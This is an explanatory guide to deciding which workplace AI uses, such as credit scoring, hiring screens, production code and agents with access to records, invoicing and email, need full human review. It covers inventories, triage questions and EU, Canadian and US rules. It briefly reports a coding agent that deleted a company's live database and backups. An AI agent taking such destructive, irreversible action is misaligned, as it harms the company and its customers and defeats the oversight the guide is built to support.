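# Workplace AI uses that need full review: credit decisions, hiring screens, production code and agents with access to customer records, invoicing and email

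## What makes a workplace use of AI high-stakes

A workplace use of AI is high-stakes when an error causes large harm or harm that is hard to undo. Most office use is not high-stakes. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy an email or shorten a report reads the result and loses ten minutes if it is poor. Four uses carry far more risk: helping decide who gets credit; screening job applicants; writing production code, which runs in the live service and can affect customers, data or money; and running AI agents, which take actions in other software, such as sending an email or changing a record.

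A single error in any of these uses can cause harm. A lender might turn down a baker who applies to buy an oven on instalments because its scoring model confuses her with a namesake who once defaulted. A screening tool might count a technician's two years of parental leave as missing experience and rank him below the cut-off, so no recruiter opens his application. A clean-up script that a coding assistant wrote for a test database might run against the live one and delete customers' orders. An agent that handles invoices might receive new bank details from a fraudster posing as a regular supplier, update the record and pay the fraudster.

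Both the deletion and the fraud are plausible. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a 30-hour outage in April 2026 after a coding agent deleted its live database and the backups, according to its founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. An agent that pays invoices takes over a job in which people already get tricked into paying impostors. The FBI put 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose by email as a supplier or a manager, at $3 billion, most of it sent by wire transfer, CyberScoop reported.

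### How these uses differ from drafting and summarising

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A supplier's accuracy figure covers only the probability. A summarising tool may well make more mistakes than a credit model and still be safer, because a clumsy summary wastes a reader's time, while a wrong refusal of credit can lose a small business a season's income.

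Whether an error can be undone matters as much. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which governs automated decisions in federal departments, has four impact levels, ranging from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, similarly judges an agent's risk by the scope and reversibility of its actions and by its autonomy. Reversibility depends partly on how the organisation sets up its systems. If an agent deletes a database table, the organisation can restore it from a tested backup that the agent can't reach, but could lose the data permanently if the same password opens both the database and the backup. A lender can easily reverse a credit refusal on paper, but by then a baker who needed the money may have lost the summer trade.

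The stakes also rise with the number of people affected. A recruiter's bad habit affects only the applications that recruiter reads, but a screening tool applies the same habit to every application, so it works like a policy that nobody approved. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that sets a system's level under the directive, comes with advice to repeat the assessment more often where volumes are high or the system affects many people.

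Some errors also take longer to notice than others. People notice a deleted database within minutes, though in a case like PocketOS that is already too late. A misdirected payment may go unnoticed for weeks, until the real supplier asks for its money. A wrongly rejected applicant may never be noticed, because an employer sees only how the people it hired perform, and a lender sees only whether the borrowers it approved repay. Both could use a faulty tool for years and see satisfactory results on every dashboard, so someone has to check specifically for wrongful rejections.

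People harmed by a result often don't know enough to contest it. The baker knows about the refusal and can ask for reasons. The technician gets a polite email and has no reason to suspect that software ranked him. A customer whose order vanished can complain, but only the company can find out why it happened.

Drafting and summarising are usually low-stakes by these measures, because the person who asked for the text reads it and can discard it before it is used. They are safe only while that check is in place. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a summary of a news article for colleagues falls outside the directive, but a summary of a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility falls inside it, even if the software is the same. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, draws the same contrast between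 a chat interface that answers employees' general questions and a system that ranks applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

Tools that only advise are harder to classify, and governments disagree about them. Canada's guide covers any system that gives a score, recommendation or summary to the official who makes an administrative decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that the draft EU guidelines are broadly similar. A recruitment tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even where a human makes the final choice. The law firm ADVANT Nctm adds that purely preparatory work, such as sorting documents, can fall outside the high-risk category if the tool does not assess the case itself.

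The US government uses a different test for its own hiring. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the Office of Personnel Management that binds only federal agencies, the test is whether the AI output serves as "a principal basis" for the decision. It generally does not if an official independently reads the record and reasons from it. If officials in practice ratify what the tool produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if an official signs the decision. A job announcement written by AI is normally low-risk, but not if the responsible official adopts it without a substantive, documented review.

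The American test correctly locates the source of harm, but it is awkward to apply before launch because the answer depends on how carefully people will read files six months later. The Canadian test depends only on what the tool produces and who receives it. A company does better to classify tools by the Canadian test and treat the human check as a safeguard it must then prove works. Canada's own scoring is similar: even strong safeguards lower a project's raw risk score by at most 15%.

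### Decisions about people and actions on systems

Credit decisions and hiring screens are decisions about people, and the law already requires reasons and records for them. A US lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant they have a right to them. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI in both fields. Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, an organisation using such a system must tell people that it is being used to help make decisions about them, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

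Production code and agents act on systems, and most duties for these uses come from security practice, contracts and a company's internal controls. Singapore's framework for agents, which is guidance rather than law, is a fair sample of current thinking. It recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, along with checkpoints that require human approval, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Fintech News Singapore reports that the checkpoints matter most for irreversible actions such as payments.

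Because of this difference in origin, a refused borrower or rejected applicant may have a right to an answer, so an outsider will eventually ask for the file. With code and agents, people might not ask for records until something breaks, and the records exist only if the company chose to keep them.

The safeguards differ too. For credit and hiring, a company must be able to give reasons for its decisions, compare results across groups of applicants, and let applicants appeal. For code and agents, it needs narrow access, tests, backups and a pause before any step that can't be undone. Some uses need both sets of safeguards. For example, an agent that emails a customer to refuse them more time to pay is both acting on a system and making a decision about a person.

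### Full review and the two lighter regimes

Full review is the strictest set of rules a company applies to its own uses of AI. A named person approves the use before launch. People then review consequential outputs, such as a credit refusal, a job rejection, a change to production code or a payment, before they take effect. Throughout, the company keeps an audit trail from which an outsider can reconstruct what data the system received, what it produced, who acted on the output and why. Reviewers must have the information, time, skill and authority to change the output, so a clerk who clicks "approve" beside a score with no supporting information does not count as human review.

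Spot checks suit uses where errors are a nuisance that someone can fix later, such as routing customer questions to the right team or writing product descriptions for a web shop. Outputs take effect immediately, and a responsible manager checks a sample afterwards. If the sample is poor, the manager moves the use up to full review.

Everything else, such as tidying an email, is ordinary use under a general policy. The policy lists the approved tools and the data that staff must keep out of them, and each employee is responsible for what they send.

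Spot checks take much less work than full review, but they are suited to errors that repeat and can wait to be fixed. A random check of one paid invoice in twenty has a 95% chance of missing a single fraudulent payment, and even if it finds the fraud, the money has already gone.

Canada's directive also sets stricter requirements at higher levels. Under its 2023 text, systems at the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision. The third level also needs approval to operate from the department's deputy head, and the fourth needs it from the Treasury Board. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The US federal rules have a single threshold, above which agencies must test systems before deployment, monitor them continuously and provide human oversight,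 among other practices listed by Mondaq. A private company can copy either design. Three levels of review are few enough for staff to remember, and the middle level suits the many uses that need only occasional review.

Full review takes a lot of resources, mostly people's time, and a company that required it for every chatbot would probably end up with reviewers who approve without reading. A company can still adopt a tool that needs full review. Kupor likewise tells US agencies that they can adopt a tool labeled high-impact, subject to conditions.

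### Provider and deployer

A provider supplies an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own work. The AI Act's legal definitions are close to this, but a company that has a credit model built for it and puts the model into service under its own name also counts as a provider, even if nobody else uses it.

Organisations that buy an AI tool are still responsible for how they use it, and the AI Act sets out their duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system runs. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.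 Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 consolidation of the Act keeps the wording of the opening duties.

This split also makes sense outside the EU, because the provider does not choose the deployer's cut-off score, know how many files each reviewer gets through in an hour, or decide which passwords an agent can access. Only the deployer can get these right. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* notes that organisations should clarify how risk and obligations are divided between them and outside parties such as model developers. A contract can settle who pays for a failure, but the baker still deals with the lender rather than the model developer. At PocketOS, one firm supplied the model, another the coding tool and a third the cloud service, but the outage still affected PocketOS and its customers.

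### The example company

This section uses an invented company with 600 staff to make the quantities easier to judge. The company sells equipment on instalments in the EU and the US, so it also lends to its customers. It uses AI in all four ways described above, and its agent has access to customer records, invoicing and email. All its figures are made up. The last column assumes that one item in a hundred goes wrong, which is a round number for illustration, not a measured error rate.

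| Work | Volume a year | Per working day (250 days) | Errors a year at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | 12,000 | 48 | 120 |
| Job applications | 8,000 | 32 | 80 |
| Merged code changes | 5,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Agent actions, all kinds | 50,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Agent actions on supplier invoices (included above) | 10,000 | 40 | 100 |

A system that is 99% accurate would still get 120 of 12,000 credit applications wrong. Some of those errors would be loans the company should have refused, which it would discover when the borrowers stopped paying. The rest would be refusals of applicants it should have approved.

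Many of the agent's 50,000 actions a year will be trivial, such as looking up an address or adding a note to a record, so their number overstates the risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic. At that rate, the example company's agent would take 400 irreversible actions a year, or between one and two every working day. The true number would almost certainly be higher, because software engineering made up about half of the activity in Anthropic's data and finance and accounting only 4%, whereas a fifth of this agent's actions concern supplier invoices. Any of those 10,000 invoice actions that releases a payment or changes a supplier's bank details needs a human decision first, while address lookups can go ahead without one.

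## Finding every AI use in the organisation

An organisation can only check the AI uses it knows about, so the work begins with an AI inventory that has one entry for each use. Most companies already have a list of software, but marking the AI products on it is not enough, because one product can have several uses. For example, one chatbot licence can cover a sales manager who wants notes of a meeting and a recruiter who pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five, though only the recruiter's use can keep someone from getting a job.

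US federal agencies, which must list their AI uses every year, also count this way. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency builds, buys or uses AI. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives Microsoft's Copilot assistant separate lines for meeting transcripts, email sorting and first drafts. A product list can hide far more serious uses than these, because a name like Copilot Chat doesn't show that clinical staff use the tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave clinical staff Copilot Chat and other general chat tools without proper oversight, which created risks for patient safety, according to FedScoop's account of the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat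 Tools for Clinical Use*.

How finely to split the entries is a matter of judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax service (the IRS), Congress's watchdog GAO objected to an entry that covered one model in three settings. The IRS had built the model to pick tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now used it to pick returns they suspected of non-compliance. IRS officials replied that the goal was similar in all three settings. GAO's argument is stronger, because each setting affects different taxpayers and carries its own risks. A workable rule is to open a new entry whenever a use affects different people or has different consequences for them. Under this rule, a hundred employees who use the same chatbot to tidy emails can share one entry.

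### Where to look, in order

The search goes fastest if it starts with records and leaves conversations until last, when the person doing it knows what to ask about.

Purchasing and expense records are a good place to start. Contracts, invoices and company-card statements show the supplier, the price and usually a budget holder, who is a good first guess at the owner. Expense claims also show small monthly subscriptions that bypassed the purchasing department. These records miss free tools, tools that employees pay for privately, and AI inside products the company has bought for years. An MIT study reported by Fortune (2025) found that only 40% of companies had bought official chatbot subscriptions, while employees at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The study drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, so the gap is more believable than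 the exact figures.

Going through the supplier list name by name is safer than searching the contracts for "AI". IRS procurement staff told GAO that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants, not the technology. The officials in charge of the contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities, had not known that the firm used AI.

The next source is sign-in logs. Many companies let staff log in to outside services with their work account, and the identity system records the user, service and time of each sign-in. A list of every service used in the past three months will include free tools and trials that purchasing never saw. Web-traffic logs add sites that people use with a private account, provided they are on a company laptop or network. Neither log covers someone who uses a private account on their own phone over mobile data, and neither shows what the person was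 doing. Some systems keep sign-ins for only a few weeks, so a tool that finance opens once a quarter may not appear. In the EU, the searcher should talk to the data protection officer and any works council before reading logs about named staff.

The third place to look is the list of apps connected to email, accounting and the CRM, the system that holds customer records. When an employee installs a meeting assistant or an email helper, a consent screen usually asks for standing access to a mailbox or calendar. Administrators can see what access each app has been given, so this is the first source that separates tools that only read from tools that can send or change something. The list doesn't cover text that employees copy and paste into AI tools, and it leaves out many browser extensions because they read whatever is on the screen. Administrators also can't tell from the names which apps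 contain AI, so someone has to look up the unfamiliar ones.

The search also covers logins that belong to programs. A service account is a login for software that runs without a person operating it, and an access key is a long password that one program sends to another. AI agents and home-made scripts often use these. For every key to an AI supplier, a cloud platform or a business system, the searcher needs to know who created it, what it can change and when a program last used it. An agent that uses an employee's login won't show up in this check, because its actions look like the employee's. Several programs may also share one key and look like a single use.

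Code repositories, where developers store their software, are quick to search. A search can look for AI suppliers' library names, web addresses and model names, and for the settings files of some coding assistants. This finds AI that the company has built into its own product, along with the scripts that use some of the mystery keys. It won't find code that a developer pasted from a chatbot, which looks like any other code, or a macro on somebody's laptop. It will also miss a scoring model that an analyst built with an ordinary statistics library, unless the search covers those libraries.

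The sixth source is AI added to software the company already uses. Suppliers of HR, lending and CRM software add AI features in routine updates, and some arrive already switched on. These features are easy to miss because they involve no new purchase or login, and OMB tells agencies to count AI embedded in other systems for the same reason. For each important system, the administrator should check the settings and the past year's release notes, then ask the supplier in writing which functions use AI, which are active in the company's account, whose model runs them and how the supplier will announce changes. The answer will depend on what the supplier calls AI, and it won't show whether anyone relies on the feature.

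By this stage the company has a long list of tools but only a rough idea of what people do with them, so the next step is to interview staff. Walking through last week's work and asking where software wrote, scored, ranked or decided something works better than asking "Do you use AI?" The company should also run an amnesty, a fixed period of perhaps four weeks in which nobody faces discipline for declaring a tool. A senior manager should put that promise in writing, and everyone who declares a tool should be told whether they can keep it, must switch to an approved one, or must stop using it by a given date. Some uses will still go unreported because people forget to mention them in interviews or don't believe the amnesty will be honoured.

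### What an entry records

Each entry needs nine facts: the owner, the purpose, the people affected, what the output triggers, the data the system reads, the systems it can write to, the provider, the model version and the current checks. The owner should be someone who runs the work and can stop the use, which usually rules out the IT department. The entry for what the output triggers should name the action that follows, such as a rejection email or a payment, and not just the output itself, such as a score.

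OMB's form includes some of the same information, such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and its data. It has no field for the model version or the systems the AI can change. A company that runs agents needs to record both, because a supplier can replace a model overnight and the damage an agent can do depends on which systems it can change.

Here is one entry from the example company. It came up in an interview, although the licence was already on the purchasing list under "meeting notes".

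| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | No. 31: ranking applicants for field-technician jobs |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Purpose | Choose which applications a recruiter reads first |
| People affected | About 400 applicants a year |
| What the output triggers | The recruiter picks interviewees from the top 20 for each vacancy; everyone else gets a rejection email |
| Data read | CVs and application forms, which the recruiter pastes in |
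| Systems it can write to | None; the recruiter copies the ranking into the HR system |
| Provider | The supplier of the company's general chatbot |
| Model version | The supplier's default on 1 October 2026; it can change without notice |
| Present checks | The recruiter reads the top 20; nobody reads the rest |
| Last confirmed | 1 October 2026, by the owner |

Each AI use keeps its identification number permanently, even if someone renames it. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that some agencies don't keep the required identifiers, so nobody can track their entries from year to year.

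### From 9 tools to 52 uses

The example company's purchasing manager was confident that it had nine AI tools. The count changed as follows, with invented figures as before.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and expense records | +9 | 9 tools |
| Sign-in logs | +16 | 25 tools |
| Connected apps | +8 | 33 tools |
| Service accounts and access keys | +3 | 36 tools |
| Code repositories | +2 | 38 tools |
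| Features inside existing software | +5 | 43 provisional entries |
| Interviews: trials that nobody uses any more | −7 | 36 entries |
| Interviews: extra uses of tools already on the list | +11 | 47 uses |
| Interviews and amnesty: uses nobody had declared | +5 | 52 uses |

Purchasing had found 9 of the 38 tools. Counts alone understate the importance of the later steps. One of the five vendor features, in lending software the company has had for six years, ranks customers in arrears for the collections team. Even perfect logs would not have revealed the 11 extra uses, including the technician ranking, because the tools behind them were already on the list.

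The unit also changes from tools to uses halfway down, and a manager who reports "we went from 9 to 52" should say so. Otherwise it sounds as if staff had brought in 43 products without approval.

### What surveys can tell an employer

Surveys give some idea of how much AI use employers don't know about. The largest is *Trust, Use and Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). KPMG, a consultancy, was a partner, but the University of Melbourne team led the design, data collection and analysis. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom intentionally use AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports the survey's result on concealment.

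Three smaller surveys asked about unapproved or unsupervised AI tools. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo. MarketingProfs covers one by the security news site Cybernews, and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers one that ran on the polling platform Pollfish.

| Survey | Sample | Question, as reported | Result |
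|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG (HRD) | Workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Not transparent about AI use at work, or avoided revealing it | 57% |
| Cybernews (MarketingProfs) | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Uses AI tools for work that the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| Lenovo (HRD) | 6,000 full-time staff of large organisations in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Uses AI without oversight from IT | Up to a third |
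| Pollfish (HRD) | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | Uses personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |

The results range from a third to three-quarters mostly because the questions differ. In the Pollfish survey, 52% of workers had employers that supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many who found their own may have broken no rule. The Melbourne question doesn't separate people who hid their use from people who never thought to mention it. Sponsors matter too, since Lenovo sells technology to employers and Cybernews has readers who worry about security.

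In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about the unapproved tools and supported them, and executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools themselves. Team leaders therefore know about much of the AI use that IT can't see, so interviewing them for the inventory should uncover a good deal of it.

A survey gives the organisation a good reason to search for AI uses, but it can't replace any step of the search, because self-report can't show what the AI is doing. If the Cybernews rate held at the example company, about 354 of its 600 staff would be using unapproved tools. All 354 might be using the same grammar checker, or one might be using AI to rank job applicants. People also can't report AI that they don't recognise inside familiar software, and some won't admit to breaking a rule even in an anonymous survey.

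### What auditors found in US federal inventories

The US government runs the largest public inventory of AI uses. Under memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to update their inventories every year. Agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories by 22 December and publish what they could by 28 January 2026. They list most uses individually, including those still in development and those just retired. Twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings or booking travel, need only a single collective line, unless the agency judges a use "high-impact", the federal label for AI that needs extra safeguards.

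A company can use the collective line to avoid hundreds of trivial entries, but it should not adopt the whole list of twenty uses. The list includes "Generating code using AI", and code that reaches a live system needs its own entry.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% on the year before. FedScoop puts the rise at nearly 70%. The two started from different totals for 2024. GovExec used 1,757, while another FedScoop article gives an updated count of 2,133. A longer list also doesn't always mean more AI use. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to changed reporting, chiefly the inclusion of research projects.

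The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined the Department of Agriculture's list of 82 operational AI uses. The inspectors could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, because the department relied solely on a yearly request for owners of AI uses to report them. Of the 82 uses, 73 had gone into operation without the security authorisation that department rules require. In response, the department agreed to add an AI checklist to every IT purchase and to look for new AI in systems it had already authorised.

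GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory left out tools from contractors, including ID.me's identity checks and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The officials responsible knew that the IRS had a process for governing AI but did not realise that it applied to AI they had bought. The inventory also had 62 entries with at least one flaw, such as no stated benefit or no indication of whether the system was running. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews after staff cuts, and officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. Accepting partial entries is a sensible way to start a list, but a reviewer cannot judge the harm a use could do from only a name and a contact.

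### How inventories fail

A one-time inventory quickly goes out of date. The IRS had 126 AI uses in June 2025 and 225 by December, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). In November 2022 the IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it didn't add the tool to its inventory until June 2025. The FBI published a list of 50 uses in January 2026, and later that year its chief AI officer cited 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Some of the difference may be uses the bureau kept off the public list, but a yearly list can't show how many.

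To keep the list current, the organisation should update it after events that already leave a record: a purchase, a new connected app, a new access key, a supplier's release notes, an owner's departure. Owners should also confirm their entries every quarter. At ten minutes each, the example company's 52 entries would take about nine hours a quarter. When a use ends, its entry should stay on the list with an end date, because readers can't tell from a missing entry whether the use stopped. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition image software was in the 2023 federal inventory but missing from the 2024 one.

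Fear of a ban does more lasting damage. If the first people to declare a tool lose it the next day, nobody will declare anything in the next amnesty. The company should stop a declared use at once only if it could do serious harm before anyone reviews it, and should offer a replacement. Employees can continue all other declared uses while they wait for a decision. Some teams also have good reasons for not declaring a tool. IRS criminal investigators said they might have left tools out because listing them would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a fuller one in a restricted list, which would also suit a company's fraud team.

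The last failure is that people disagree about what counts as AI. Between 2021 and 2023, officials at the US Small Business Administration believed they had no AI to report, ExecutiveGov writes, yet the agency had publicly acknowledged using it to detect fraud in loan programmes. Official definitions also change. Federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. At the example company, one of the five AI uses discovered late was a spreadsheet that scores equipment dealers, using weights an analyst had fitted to old sales data. The analyst had never called it AI. The inventory should include anything that scores, ranks, recommends or acts, whatever its users call it, because nobody reviews a use that isn't listed, and an unnecessary entry takes only ten minutes a quarter.

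## Deciding which uses need full review

The next step after the inventory is to sort its entries by how much review each use needs. Four questions are enough to do this, and a serious answer to any one of them puts a use into full review. An answer is serious only if an error could do real harm. The example company counts a lost job, loan or essential service as real harm, along with any single error that costs more than 10,000 euros. A smaller firm would set a lower limit.

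1. Does the output affect a person's access to credit, work or another essential good, such as housing or insurance? The answer is serious if the tool scores, ranks, filters or recommends people, even if an employee makes the final decision.
2. Can the use change live systems, money or communications with outsiders? The answer is serious if one wrong action could stop the service, pay the wrong party or commit the company to something costly.
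3. Who can undo the effect, and how fast? The answer is serious if nobody inside the company can reverse real harm within a working day.
4. Would anyone notice an error before it took effect? The answer is serious if harmful errors could slip through and repeat for months.

Asking the questions in this order saves time. The first two usually take a minute because the inventory already records who is affected, what the output triggers and which systems the AI can write to. The last two take longer because the owner has to find out whether anyone has tested the backup or how quickly the bank can recall a payment. But the last two also catch uses that look harmless. A chatbot that tells a technician how to wire an oven decides nothing about anyone and changes no system, but a wrong answer could cause an electric shock, which can't be undone. A tool that suggests tax codes for an accountant to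 copy could repeat one wrong code through a year of returns.

One serious answer is enough to require full review, but the owner should still answer the remaining questions, because those answers show which safeguards the use needs. A serious answer to any of the first three questions requires full review even if there is already a human check.

An owner who likes a tool has a reason to play down its risks, so someone outside the team should confirm the answers. An answer of "don't know" counts as serious until the owner finds out. At 20 minutes each, the example company needs about 17 hours to sort all 52 uses.

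### Why an average is not enough

A common alternative is to score each question and take the average, but low scores can then offset serious risks. On a scale of 1 to 5, use no. 31, the ranking of field technicians, gets 5 for access to work and 1 for systems, because it can't write to any. It gets 2 for reversibility, because a recruiter can reopen an application, and 5 for detection, because nobody reads the applications below the top 20. The average is 3.25. If full review starts at 3.5, this tool gets only spot checks, even though it decides who gets an interview.

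Longer questionnaires make this worse. If the company adds six questions about matters such as payment data and public visibility, and the ranking tool scores 1 on each, its average falls to 1.9, although the risk to the 400 applicants hasn't changed. A company that prefers scores should sort uses by their highest score.

Expected loss, the average cost of errors over many years, has a similar weakness. Suppose the example company's agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, each error costs 1,500 euros, and existing checks miss 60% of the errors:

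10,000 × 0.005 × 0.60 × €1,500 = €45,000 a year

That is 50 errors, 30 of which get through. The figure is useful for budgeting, and a company of 600 people could tolerate it.

A single fraudulent payment of 400,000 euros would cost the company almost as much as nine years of ordinary errors. If such a fraud has a one-in-twenty chance of happening each year, it adds only 20,000 euros to the expected annual loss, for a total of 65,000. That total is an average of many years that cost about 45,000 euros and a few that cost 445,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such fraud is about 40%. The company therefore needs to know whether it could absorb a loss of 445,000 euros in one year, as well as what it loses on average. If it has never suffered such a fraud, it also has little basis for the one-in-twenty figure.

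Expected loss also covers only money the company itself loses. If the ranking tool rejects a good technician, the company sees no loss, so the first question has no threshold in euros.

### How the EU AI Act classifies systems

Some uses carry legal duties regardless of how the company rates them. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment and essential services such as credit. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), the list is exhaustive, so a system with any other purpose can't be high-risk under Annex III, however much harm it could cause.

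The consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July, but the Commission had not adopted a final text by 20 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The wording may still change. Sixteen arbitration bodies objected that the draft puts duties on the wrong parties, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

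The dates are firmer. Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another delay, because the dates don't depend on the technical standards being ready. Those standards are well behind schedule. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps updated. A system in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption is a weak reason to skip full review, because the applicants such a system ranks face the same risk either way.

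A tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the draft, if a provider presents a general tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing contradicts it. The European Commission warns that a deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The recruiter who ranks technicians with a general chatbot could bring those duties on the example company if the supplier has clearly ruled out hiring.

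#### Exceptions, profiling and linked systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
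- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a case.

The European Commission reads all four exemptions narrowly. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome does more than preparatory work. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a buyer can check the claim.

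No exception applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as work performance, economic situation or reliability. Software that ranks job applicants or scores individual borrowers almost always does this, so a deployer should be suspicious if a supplier claims it is exempt.

A human sign-off doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class either. Under the draft, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. Like the Canadian test, this rule lets a provider classify a tool before anyone knows how carefully staff will check its output.

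The draft also treats linked systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to agents that work through a chain of actions. Suppose one tool extracts figures from a borrower's bank statements, a second summarises them and a third proposes a credit limit. The first might qualify as procedural on its own, but the three together assess a borrower. They can keep separate entries in the inventory, but the company should sort them together.

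### How the American tests differ

The American tests differ mainly in how much a human check affects whether a use needs full review. Under the federal "high-impact" test, a use can fall outside the category if an official reasons independently of the AI's output.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, those that process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, and those that earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A covered business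 must give notice before it uses the tool and explain its decisions on request. It must also offer an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI law before the original had taken effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The legislature dropped the annual impact assessment, the risk management programme and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). Companies must still give notice and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. On request, they must tell people how to correct inaccurate data and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

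The Colorado law covers a tool that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under the two-part test described in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that there is no general exception for human review. The October draft of the state's rules went further, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). It presumes that the tool influenced the decision if the decision-maker sees a score and the decision matches it.

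Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. The state's attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

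| Test | What brings a use in | What a human check changes | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Intended purpose is on the list | Nothing by itself, under the draft guidelines | From 2 December 2027 |
| US federal "high-impact" | Output is a principal basis for a decision | Can keep a use out if the official reasons independently | To federal agencies only |
| California | Tool substantially replaces human decision-making | Can keep a use out if the reviewer meets three conditions | From 1 January 2027 |
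| Colorado | Output materially influences a consequential decision | No general exception | From 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| Example company's own test | One serious answer | Can't cancel a serious answer to the first three questions | Now |

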